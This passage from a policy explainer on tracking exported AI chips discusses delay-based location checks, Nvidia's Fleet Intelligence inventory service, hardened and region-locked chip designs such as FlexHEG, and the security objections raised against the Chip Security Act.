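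Feldgoise says that delay-based verification has "serious limitations". Voltgrid News, relaying another outlet's account of the CSET work, reports that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, so it can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. This is a particular problem in South-East Asia, where the Malaysian data-centre hub of Johor Bahru is just across a narrow strait from Singapore. Inspectors avoid this problem by visiting the site. Delay-based checks also can't show who is using a chip, though an inspection might not reveal a remote customer either.

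CSET's researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, with physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads. They expect location checks to produce such leads and make smuggling more expensive. Some smugglers might give up as a result, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how many.

### Where CSET and IAPS disagree

Avellar and Grunewald had published their own ratings through IAPS in August 2026, two months before the CSET study. They rated each method's effectiveness as low, medium or high, and also how much access it needs:

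| Method | CSET's four criteria | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Meets all four | High | Invasive |
| Delay-based verification | Meets all four | High | Not invasive |
| Sending chips back | Falls short on security | High | Relatively invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Falls short on security | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
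| Video walkthrough | Falls short on security | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Export documents | Not one of its five categories | Low | Not invasive |

The two teams agree on the first two methods and broadly on video, which Avellar and Grunewald also consider easy to fake. They disagree about sending chips back for inspection, perhaps partly because they mean different things by it. The scheme that Avellar and Grunewald rate so highly has random selection, a deadline of a day or two, and US staff who receive the chips. Without a tight deadline, the holder would have time to fetch the chip from China or prepare a convincing copy.

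They also judge methods by different standards. CSET asked which methods a company could rely on when it has to show where its chips are, so a security weakness rules a method out. Avellar and Grunewald say that a check some people evade can still be worth having if it makes evasion more costly. They want to layer several checks, using signal timing routinely and video or a visit when something looks wrong. A return request could be part of that system even if it is too weak to use alone.

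The right verdict on sending chips back for inspection is probably somewhere between the two. It is a strong test against a smuggler who has already sold the chips, provided that the embassy checks the device key and not just the label. It is weaker against a company that keeps its GPUs together in one Chinese data centre and can fly any of them out at short notice.

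## What tracking do chipmakers offer today?

Nvidia offers data centres free software, called Fleet Intelligence, that lists their GPUs by serial number, attests the newer ones and gives a location for each server. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. At first, the company presented it as a way to keep GPUs running well. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia also presented it as a defence against smuggling and said it would require some cloud companies to use it.

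### What Fleet Intelligence records

The customer installs an *agent*, a small program that runs in the background on each server and sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. According to the notes that come with the agent's source code (Nvidia, 2026), the readings include each GPU's power use, temperature, speed and errors, and the state of the server's processor, disks and network. A data centre might use them to notice a cooling fault before it damages a GPU. The agent can't change a GPU's settings, and it should use less than 1% of the server's processor time, according to Nvidia's *Usage*, a guide for administrators. Customers can read the source code to check what the agent sends.

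An export officer would be more interested in the inventory. Nvidia's *Get detailed node information*, a reference page for programmers, shows that the service can list each GPU's serial number, UUID, board identifier and firmware version, along with the serial number of its chassis. One record can therefore link identifiers that repairs and resale tend to separate.

Version 1.3 of the service fixed a bug in its inventory that gave duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs, according to Nvidia's release notes, *Fleet Intelligence*. A data centre operator would hardly notice such a bug, but in an export audit, two GPUs with the same serial number could look like fraud.

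### Which chips can prove their identity

Fleet Intelligence monitors five generations of data-centre GPU, from the A100 of 2020 to Rubin, but attests only Blackwell and Rubin. The attestation result appears in the customer's inventory. Nvidia limits attestation to machines with confidential mode off, so a cloud company that rents out GPUs in confidential mode would need to attest them separately.

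For an H100 or H200, Fleet Intelligence relies on what the agent reports. The holder controls the server and can edit the agent's code, so a skilled holder could probably enrol a thousand H100s that don't exist, with invented temperatures and power readings. Attestation would make it much harder to do this with B200s.

Many of the chips already abroad are Hopper models, and Nvidia hasn't announced a plan to extend the check to them.

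### Who sees the data

The customer's staff see the inventory by logging in to a cloud portal that Nvidia runs, so the data is on Nvidia's servers too. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by BIS, so BIS would get its information from the company it is auditing.

Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. An official could use the signature to check that nobody had edited the report after Nvidia produced it. But if an operator altered the agent to send a false serial number for an H100, Nvidia's service could sign a report containing that number.

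Customers also decide how long the service keeps their data. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default of 365 days. The charges in the Super Micro case became public more than a year after the earliest sales, so an investigator in a similar case might find that the first records had been deleted. Regular signed reports, stored by someone other than the customer, would solve this.

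### What opting in means

In December 2025 Nvidia called the service "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and said its GPUs had no kill switches or backdoors. A GPU reports to Fleet Intelligence only after an administrator installs the agent and enrols it by giving it a code that links the server to the customer's account. The administrator can stop the agent at any time, or cancel the enrolment with a single command.

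Machines can easily leave the service, but their departure is recorded. The service logs its last contact with each machine and marks those that stop reporting as offline. Customers can set it to remove machines automatically after a long period without contact, but inventory reports still list them with the date of removal. An auditor could therefore use the reports to ask where those machines had gone, which most export records don't allow today.

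The agent also has an offline mode for servers without a network connection, in which it saves its readings to files. The operator would then have to hand over the files, and could edit them first.

### What Nvidia has said about location

The claim that Fleet Intelligence locates chips by timing their replies comes from a December 2025 Reuters report. In the version published by The Standard, an unnamed Nvidia official said the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to give a sense of a chip's location "on par with" other internet-based services. Other people told Reuters that the software would draw on the GPUs' confidential computing features. TechInformed, summarising the same report, added that the feature could estimate which country a chip was in and that Nvidia had shown it privately to customers.

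Nvidia's formal statement at the time described only a customer-installed agent that would monitor "fleet health, integrity, and inventory", and did not mention location. The German technology site heise asked Nvidia about the timing feature and got the same statement, as it reported in *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*.

Nvidia's software lets customers view their GPUs by "compute zone", a group of machines at the same physical or cloud location, but the zone is a label that the operator can set. According to *Inventory*, part of Nvidia's current user guide, the service displays whatever zone the agent passes to it, or "Unassigned" if there is none, so an operator in Shenzhen could enter "Kuala Lumpur". Some journalists, including at Tom's Hardware, took the zones in Nvidia's announcement as evidence that the software could detect where the hardware was.

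Fleet Intelligence has a separate field for location. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* lists each server's city, region, country, latitude, longitude and public internet address. It doesn't explain how the service determines the location. Nvidia may be using a database that estimates location from an internet address, since these usually return the same types of details, but this is a guess. The release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.9 don't mention a timing check.

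On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said publicly that its Fleet Intelligence tool verifies location as well as identity. The claim that the tool uses signal delay is still based on what an unnamed official told Reuters a year earlier.

The method makes a large difference. Suppose that Straits Cloud, the imaginary Malaysian company, enrols 1,000 B200s in Kuala Lumpur and later sends 200 of them to Shenzhen. If it leaves those 200 disconnected, they show up as offline. But it could also reconnect them and route their traffic through a computer in Kuala Lumpur:

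| What the service checks | What it would find for the 200 GPUs in Shenzhen |
|---|---|
| Attestation | A valid signature, because the GPUs are genuine |
| Compute zone | "Kuala Lumpur", because Straits Cloud typed it |
| Internet address | An address in Malaysia |
| Reply time to a nearby server | At least 25 milliseconds over fibre, too slow to confirm that the GPUs are in Kuala Lumpur |

Without a timing check, the inventory could show all 1,000 GPUs as verified and in Malaysia. A timing check could expose the move, but only if Nvidia timed the GPUs' own signatures from a nearby server and set a strict time limit. An estimate "on par with" other internet services might be accurate enough for a dashboard, but those services don't usually face people trying to hide chips worth tens of millions of dollars.

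### Nvidia's requirement for cloud companies

On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. The requirement was reportedly meant to give Nvidia another way to monitor where its chips were in use. Nvidia was not immediately available to comment.

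On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all *neoclouds* outside the United States, not just those in South-East Asia. A neocloud is a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, unlike a general provider such as Amazon. Nvidia didn't mention partner status when it announced this requirement, so it didn't confirm that detail of Bloomberg's report. It also gave no start date and didn't say what would happen to a neocloud that refused.

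Nvidia introduced the service as optional, but it is about to become compulsory for these companies. Nvidia can enforce this without a new law because neoclouds need further deliveries of its GPUs. One reseller's reaction suggests that the incentive works. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that his company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

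The threat is much weaker against a company that doesn't need Nvidia's goodwill, such as a shell company that buys servers once through a reseller. It can ship them to China without installing the agent. To discover that these GPUs were never enrolled, Nvidia would have to match its sales records against the inventory and ask distributors who the final buyer was. It has the serial numbers to do this but hasn't said it will.

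Coverage is also still small. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors over 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the number is growing, but Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Nvidia's total doesn't separate the chips that Fleet Intelligence can attest from the older ones it can't.

In the Super Micro case, a requirement to enrol every GPU would have made Company-1's missing servers harder to hide. The defendants could have tried to enrol the real servers from China and disguise their internet address, but they would have had to persuade the Chinese buyers to leave a monitoring program running and connected to an American company.

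### AMD, Intel and Google

AMD publishes free tools for data centres to monitor their AMD GPUs, but it has no publicly known service that estimates where those GPUs are. This matters to regulators because a rule that only Nvidia could meet would either exempt AMD, its main American rival, or stop AMD's exports until AMD caught up.

Intel's main contribution is Trust Authority, an attestation service that can give a customer evidence about a server's Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs, but not about the building they are in.

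Google keeps most of its TPUs in its own data centres. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips and others in its data centres for security. Tracking is much easier for a company that controls the building, the network and the chips than for one that has sold its chips, so Google's experience doesn't show that Nvidia could track chips in a customer's data centre.

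### Outside suppliers

Some companies that don't make AI chips have technology that might help to identify or locate them.

GeoComply, a Canadian company, checks where online gamblers are so that a betting site can refuse customers in places where it has no licence. On a phone, it can compare the satellite location, nearby Wi-Fi networks and internet address, and look for signs that the user is faking them. GPUs already in data centres have no satellite or Wi-Fi receivers, so they can't provide most of this evidence. GeoComply's experience with people who disguise their internet traffic would be more relevant to tracking chips.

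Multibeam, a California company, makes machines that draw circuit patterns on silicon with electron beams. Chip factories normally use a mask to print the same pattern on every chip, but Multibeam's machines can draw a different pattern on each one, including a permanent identifying number. A factory would have to add the number during manufacture, so this method can't help with existing chips. The number would also identify a chip without showing where it is, and Nvidia's chips already have unique numbers in their fuses.

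Fortaegis, a Dutch company, develops hardware for proving a device's identity. A server builder or chipmaker would have to design such hardware into a product and make it hard to separate from the GPU. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave the security hardware in Malaysia and send the GPU to China.

All three companies could gain customers from a law that required location checks or stronger chip identities. That doesn't make their technology bad, but before relying on a supplier's account of it, a regulator should ask for tests of whether a determined chip holder could defeat it.

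### What is available now

The table covers Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and the closest equivalents from other makers, as of December 2026.

| Feature | Nvidia | Other makers |
|---|---|---|
| Stored serial number | Ships | Ships on some AMD server cards and on Amazon's Trainium |
| Attestation | Ships from Hopper onwards, but customers choose whether to use it; Fleet Intelligence uses it only on Blackwell and Rubin | Ships on AMD and Intel server processors, which is not proof of a GPU's identity |
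| Maker's fleet monitoring | Optional for most customers; Nvidia says it will require it for neoclouds outside the US | No publicly known equivalent for chips in customers' data centres |
| Location estimate | Optional, through Fleet Intelligence; method unpublished | Google reportedly tracks chips in its own data centres |
| Location proof to a regulator | Prototype only, built by outsiders on an H100 | No publicly known product |
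| Resistance to the holder | Partial: ships with protection against altered firmware, but the design excludes sophisticated physical attacks | Varies; no publicly known AI chip designed to prove its location against the holder's wishes |

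## Why is no chip built for tracking on sale yet?

Nvidia has sold secure GPUs with serial numbers since the H100, so the common claim that nobody sells them is out of date. No AI chip on the market can yet prove its location even when its holder wants to hide it.

People who argue about whether tracking is feasible often mean different things by it. Four versions come up:

- *Inspections and company reports*, which need nothing new from the chip.
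- A *software check*, in which a chip that already has a device key answers a landmark server.
- A *hardened chip*, which would keep its key secret even from a holder with a good laboratory.
- A *region-locked chip*, which would slow down or stop unless it could prove that it was in a permitted place.

Engineers have demonstrated a software check on an H100. Nobody has publicly shown a working hardened or region-locked AI chip.

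### When the owner is the adversary

Confidential computing is already designed on the assumption that a GPU's owner might cheat, but only in fairly limited ways. For example, Straits Cloud, the imaginary company that rented Mei an H100, needed to keep the GPU working to keep her as a customer.

If somebody cuts the GPU's power, Mei's records stay secret, but an export officer can no longer tell where the chip is. The design also has to withstand a different kind of attack, because a smuggler can take the GPU out of its server, keep it on a bench for months and ruin a few others while learning how to open it. Ansari quotes a report from RAND, an American think tank, which found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

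How much this matters depends on who is attacking. Ansari expects a company that wants to evade the rules to attack mostly through software, which signed firmware already makes difficult. A well-funded criminal group could buy equipment that measures a chip's power use or radio emissions while it signs a message, and might work out the key from those measurements. It could also disturb the chip's voltage at the right instant to make it skip a check. A government might have a laboratory that can cut a chip open and edit its circuits with an ion beam. Ansari thinks that even a government couldn't afford to do this to thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a government planting a flaw at the design stage or in the factory, which would affect a whole production run.

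Chip smugglers probably come somewhere between the company and the government. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used only a hair dryer, but people who can move $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks could pay for a laboratory if they needed one.

Ansari argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and criminals, and ensure that attacks by governments leave traces an inspector could find. The first standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because complying would mean a smuggler couldn't have the chip in China at all. An attack would therefore have to cost more than the smuggler's profit on the chip.

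The difference in adversaries explains why today's GPUs fall short, but not why nobody has built a better one. Makers of payment cards have long had to design against attackers who have the card in hand. According to Ansari, their experience suggests that this protection takes chip area, power and design effort. An AI chip is much larger and hotter than a payment card, but the key, which needs the most protection, is small.

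### The missing parts

A chip that resisted its holder would need improvements in four places:

| Part | What recent Nvidia GPUs have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | A secret in the fuses that only a security processor can read | Proven protection against someone who probes the chip or measures its power use |
| Tamper resistance | A package that is hard to open without damage | Sensors that detect an intrusion and erase the key |
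| Firmware updates | Signature checks, and a way for verifiers to reject old versions | A way to make an unwilling holder install an update |
| Response to a failed check | Nvidia can revoke the certificate, but the chip still runs in ordinary mode | A chip that slows down or stops |

A failed check can be useful even if the chip keeps running, because an official can use it to start an investigation. The fourth gap therefore matters only to people who want the chip to enforce the rule by itself.

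In April 2026 Ansari rated the readiness of 20 ways to govern AI hardware. "Near-term" means that the work needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that it is only a concept. The ratings that bear on tracking are:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Chip register | Near-term |
| Location check in software | Near-term |
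| Location check in hardware, with strong tamper resistance | Requires R&D |
| Attestation that resists a government with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Off-switch built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |

The scale has a higher grade, "currently deployable", for mechanisms with a working prototype or a product. Software checks might have qualified for it because of the 2025 H100 demonstration, but Ansari chose the more cautious rating wherever sources disagreed.

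Avellar and Grunewald call delay-based checks "novel", meaning that nobody uses them for export control yet but existing technology would be enough. This agrees with Ansari's rating, but the two are not independent, because Ansari relies heavily on the 2024 paper from IAPS, where Grunewald works. Researchers at CSET, a useful third source, think that a system could be deployed at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention.

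Estimates of development time vary for the same reason that the ratings do. The figures of six months to a year are for software checks. For more demanding features, such as a meter that counts a chip's calculations, Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years for development, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. On that timeline, a company that started in January 2027 would finish development between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. A hardened chip that only had to prove its location might take less time, since it wouldn't need the meter.

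### FlexHEG

The most ambitious proposal is *FlexHEG* (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed, tamper-proof enclosure that contains the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the *guarantee processor*. The guarantee processor monitors the instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip, and can block any that break a rule. One enclosure could also hold several AI chips under a single guarantee processor.

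The designers mainly want to verify rules about AI development. Guarantee processors in different machines could exchange encrypted messages and add up their records, so that a company could prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. But the same hardware could enforce a rule about location. Suppose that Straits Cloud buys a FlexHEG machine with permission to use it in Malaysia:

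1. The regulator sends the guarantee processor a signed licence that is valid for 30 days.
2. Before the licence runs out, a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur sends a random number and times the reply. The guarantee processor signs the reply with a key that never leaves the enclosure.
3. If the reply is fast enough, the regulator issues another licence.
4. If no new licence arrives, the guarantee processor stops passing work to the GPU.
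5. If somebody drills into the enclosure, sensors make the device erase its keys. It can also blow fuses so that the chip never works again.

Straits Cloud could still ship the machine to Shenzhen, but it would stop working within a month. With a software check, a smuggler can leave the chip disconnected from the landmarks and go on using it, but a FlexHEG chip would stop working if it were left disconnected.

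*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, recommends something similar for the next generation of chips. It suggests governments could require always-on, tamper-resistant location mechanisms, so that a chip would have to prove where it was to function.

Some of these parts are similar to existing commercial products. Ansari describes a RAND proposal to cut a GPU's performance to 1% of normal when its licence expires. RAND compared this with Intel On Demand, which Intel uses to unlock features on processors that customers already own. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adapting existing components for the guarantee processor and suggests a certification process like FIPS 140-3, the US government's security standard for devices that store keys.

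Combining the parts is much harder than making each one separately. Routing all the GPU's data through the guarantee processor may slow the GPU down, and Ansari found no published work on how much. The enclosure has to keep probes out while letting heat escape from a chip that can use 700 watts. A technician couldn't open it to replace a failed part without setting off the sensors. Buyers and foreign governments would also want evidence that nobody had hidden a backdoor in the guarantee processor, which is one reason the designers favour open-source designs such as Caliptra.

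James Petrie, the former Intel engineer, has proposed spreading thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip itself instead of using an enclosure. Each block would control an essential piece of circuitry and shut it down unless the block received a valid licence. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one enclosure. Each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors leaves little room for each block to also resist power measurements and voltage attacks.

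No working FlexHEG prototype had appeared when Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, and the design was still at an early stage. Petrie and his fellow designers are "confident that some variant" is feasible, but they accept that early versions might be less secure and that strong physical protection could take several years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, dated November 2024, gave a more optimistic estimate for one variant, saying that engineers could probably design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The lack of a working prototype seventeen months later doesn't prove that estimate wrong, because it covered how long the work would take, not whether anybody would pay for it.

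### The chips already in use

Chipmakers settle a chip's design long before they first sell it, and they can't add circuits after manufacture. Nvidia had already unveiled Blackwell when IAPS published its proposal in April 2024, and lawmakers didn't introduce the Chip Security Act until May 2025. By then the design of Rubin, the next generation, was probably well advanced too. The design cycle therefore reasonably explains why there is no hardened Blackwell chip, but it will be a weaker explanation for generations that Nvidia designs from now on.

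Even if a hardened chip went on sale tomorrow, the older chips would remain in circulation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Many of these chips could receive a firmware or software update. On an H100, the update could add a program that responds to landmark servers on whatever schedule a regulator chose. It couldn't add a tamper sensor or a better-protected key, so the chip would gain a software check without being hardened.

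*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more pessimistic about updates. It states that current hardware has no location mechanisms, and that chipmakers can't add them later unless a chip already has certain firmware. The H100 demonstration shows that this claim is too sweeping for Hopper and Blackwell. The claim is more accurate for older chips without the necessary security features, and it is right about any mechanism that needs new hardware. The paper also points out that developers are getting better at training one AI model on a mixture of chips, so somebody could combine old, untracked chips with new, tracked ones and exceed a legal limit without the regulator noticing.

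In December 2025, an Nvidia official said the company was studying whether it could bring its location software to two older chip generations, Hopper and Ampere (the generation of the A100), according to Fudzilla. A year later, Fleet Intelligence still does not attest chips from either generation.

The harder problem is getting holders to install an update. Somebody in Shenzhen with 500 smuggled H100s has no reason to install it and can keep using the old firmware for as long as the chips last. An update would therefore mostly cover the chips that were already easiest to find. It would still be worth having, because whoever tracks the chips would notice if one that responds today later stopped responding.

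A chipmaker could also design an add-on processor that sits beside an existing GPU and responds to the landmarks, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests. This would work only if the GPU could not run without the add-on.

### Who would pay, and who would benefit

Confidential computing exists because hospitals and banks will pay for it, but tracking has no such customer. An honest data centre already knows where its GPUs are, so it gains little from a chip that can prove its location to somebody else, and a smuggler would pay more for a chip without that ability. The chipmaker would pay for the design work and the buyer would have to put up with the checks, while most of the benefit would go to the US government.

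Nvidia has little reason of its own to want to know where its chips are. Caro argues that Nvidia built its business so that it never had to ask where its chips went, and became enormously valuable by selling to everyone without needing to know which customers would succeed. It earns the same from a GPU that stays in Malaysia as from one that a reseller moves to China. Tracking could also add to its legal risk, because its liability for a reseller's conduct depends on what it knew, and it would be hard to overlook data showing a Malaysian customer's GPUs in Shenzhen.

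Nvidia has also argued that the problem is small. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, the company didn't answer directly. It replied that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion", which it called "a drop in the bucket" next to China's own computing power. That leaves out smuggling that nobody has detected. Epoch AI's estimate, which includes it, is substantial compared with China's own computing power.

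Owners want tracking when it protects them. Google reportedly tracks its own TPUs to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Sales of anti-theft tools could pay for much of the software that a regulator needs. But buyers will expect to be able to switch these tools off, and a regulator needs one that the owner can't switch off unnoticed.

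The incentives would change if tracked chips were easier to export. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) says that security mechanisms could allow more flexible controls and "larger shipments" to partner countries. In June 2026, six companies made a similar case in a letter to congressional leaders, quoted in NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They predicted "increased sales" and "faster export approvals". If BIS approved tracked chips in two weeks and others in six months, buyers would soon ask for tracked ones. But the draft says only that controls might become more flexible, and a chipmaker can't plan a product around that.

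For software checks, incentives look like a better explanation than technical difficulty. The team behind the H100 prototype needed only a few weeks, and Nvidia has the keys, the firmware and far more staff. Nvidia also moved faster when a law seemed likely, though it may have had other reasons. It announced Fleet Intelligence seven months after the Chip Security Act first appeared in Congress. While lawmakers were negotiating whether to put the Act in the annual defence bill, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

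### No legal duty and no standard

No US law in force yet requires chipmakers to build a location check into their products. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and Rehman reports that it was still under negotiation in mid-November. A company that spent heavily on a hardened chip before then would have been guessing at the rules, and a rival that waited could have undercut it on price.

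The technical requirements are uncertain, as are the legal ones. No publicly known standard sets out how accurately a system must locate an AI chip, or what kind of attack the chip's key must survive. Someone also has to run the landmark servers, and CSET recommends a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales, a responsibility no one has at present.

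Supporters and opponents of the Act disagree about whether testing or legislation should come first. According to the CAIS Action Fund, trade associations want proof that the technology works "at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it. The campaign group calls this a catch-22, because nobody will deploy the technology on that scale without a requirement. A demonstration on one H100 is weak evidence that the technology would work on millions of chips, but it is unreasonable to demand a full worldwide trial in advance. The flexible start that CSET recommends could resolve this, because BIS could decide after a test period whether to require a particular method.

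### "Potentially infeasible" or "of course we can do this"?

On 3 March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, came out against the Chip Security Act. SIA (2026) said it could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, described Nvidia's view very differently in an interview with MIT Technology Review that November. He said that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). He added that they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this.

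Foster is one witness with a bill to promote, so his account needs some support from other sources. He knows the subject, because he designed chips during his career as a particle physicist. In 2025 he told Reuters that Nvidia had already built much of the tracking technology into its chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. MIT Technology Review said that the private remark went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly. But the CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", which is close to what Foster heard.

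The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because they may be about different methods. SIA objected to mechanisms on the chip. The Act as drafted in November would have accepted facility inspections, company attestations (statements by the company, not signed reports from a chip) or ping-based signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company can arrange an inspection, but Foster's quotation doesn't make clear which of these methods Nvidia's representatives had in mind.

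Others in the debate also mean different things by feasibility. Tech Policy Press published an argument that real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale", partly because an intermediary with ties to China might be using a GPU in Singapore. That is a good reason to doubt how much an official can learn from a GPU's location, but it doesn't show that the GPU is hard to locate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls the available methods "mature", which is fair for tracking shipments but too generous for a check that has to withstand a chip holder determined to defeat it.

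| Version of tracking | State in 2026 | Which claim fits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and company reports | Available now | "Of course we can do this" |
| Software check on recent Nvidia GPUs | Working prototype; no large trial against people trying to cheat | "Of course we can do this", but also "new" and "untested" |
| Hardened chip | No publicly known AI chip | "Untested", and "potentially infeasible" against a government |
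| Region-locked chip, including FlexHEG | Designs, but no working prototype in Ansari's April review | "Potentially infeasible" for the next few years |

Foster wants to go beyond the Chip Security Act. He told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would introduce a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with the licence checked before the chip could connect. In 2025 he had told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. A chip that enforced such rules would be much closer to FlexHEG than to a software check, and nothing in his account suggests that Nvidia has agreed it could build one.

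## Would tracking features make chips less secure or harder to sell?

A software check that reuses the attestation on recent Nvidia GPUs would probably add little security risk. Adding new code to the GPU's firmware would increase the risk, and letting somebody use the feature to slow or stop a chip would increase it much more. The effect on sales is harder to judge, because the people arguing about it have hardly any figures.

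### The attack-surface objection

In the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), Mark Dalton argues that a worldwide network of delay-based checks would create two new attack surfaces. An *attack surface* is all the places where an attacker can try to get into a system. R Street is a think tank that favours free markets and limited government.

Dalton's first concern is the protected part of the GPU, which holds its keys and keeps confidential work private. He thinks giving it a network path would endanger the data it protects. He says CSET considered three places for the code that would sign location replies. Ordinary software was the cheapest and least secure. Dedicated hardware was the most secure, but nobody can add it to chips already in use. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise, which Dalton considers only the least bad choice.

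He is also concerned about the landmark servers. CSET's analysis calls for between 39 and 500 of them. Attackers could flood them with traffic until they stopped working, or interfere with the delays they measure.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities, because it would use the attestation system and secure channels that Nvidia already offers.

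Which side is right depends mostly on where the code goes. When Mei checks the H100 she rents from Straits Cloud, the server already passes her request to the GPU and returns the signed report. A landmark could send the same kind of request and time the answer. An attacker posing as the landmark could then send the GPU only what Mei's software can send today.

Adding new firmware is riskier, because a mistake in it could expose the keys. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that makers of most high-performance chips appear to neglect important security practices, such as having leading outside experts attack the design. It also warns that fixing a flawed security feature might require replacing millions of chips. This supports Dalton's caution about adding code, but is also a reason not to trust the existing code too much.

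| Design | What it adds | What a break-in could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections or company reports | Nothing on the chip | The inspector's or company's records |
| Program on the server that requests existing attestation | One more program and an outside connection | The server's identity and location, and possibly control of the server |
| New GPU firmware | Code in or near the part that guards the keys | Possibly device keys and confidential data, on every chip with the same flaw |
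| Landmark servers | Computers that many data centres contact | Which chips replied, when, and from which network addresses |
| Remote off-switch | A command that the chip obeys | Control over whether the chip works |

A program on the server can be dangerous if it runs with full administrator privileges. Data centres already accept this kind of risk from other monitoring software, and engineers can limit it. For example, they can publish the program's source code, restrict it to requesting attestation, and have the server open the connection itself so that the firewall can keep blocking unexpected traffic.

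Breaking into a landmark would do less damage than breaking into a GPU, because a landmark doesn't need to hold any chip's secret key. Flooding the landmarks with traffic would make thousands of honest owners' chips appear to be missing, though the chips would keep working.

Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, who wrote against the 2025 versions of the Chip Security Act, worries more about what attackers could learn. The US government and its allies use the same chips as everyone else, so an attacker who broke into the system might discover where sensitive military or infrastructure computers are. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, makes a similar point. Any central store of locations would carry this risk. A rule that covers only exported chips would not require the Pentagon's GPUs to respond to a landmark. An allied defence ministry's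 GPUs might have to, unless the rule let the ministry choose an inspection instead.

O'Grady compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while letting the government listen in. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in it the following year, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The CAIS Action Fund answers that Clipper was designed for eavesdropping, whereas a location check cannot read a customer's data. That is a big difference, but Clipper also shows that outsiders can find flaws the government missed, which is a good reason to let them attack a tracking system before any law requires it. No independent attempt to break into a working system is publicly known.

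Companies that sell location checks have an incentive to overstate how secure the checks are. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper by the advocacy group ASF and the Canadian location company GeoComply, calls the secret key in an advanced chip "unextractable". That is too strong, because researchers have already extracted attestation keys from some server processors.

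### Reporting, restricting and disabling

Arguments about control often treat three different features as one. Take again the 200 B200s that Straits Cloud secretly moves from Malaysia to Shenzhen:

| Feature | What happens to the 200 GPUs | What could go wrong for an honest owner |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a location | They keep working, but slow or missing replies may start an investigation | A network fault leads to questions from an official |
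| Restricting use by location, or *geofencing* | They slow down or stop because they cannot prove that they are in Malaysia | A network fault stops legitimate work |
| Disabling a chip remotely | They stop when somebody sends a command | A hacker or a hostile official sends the command |

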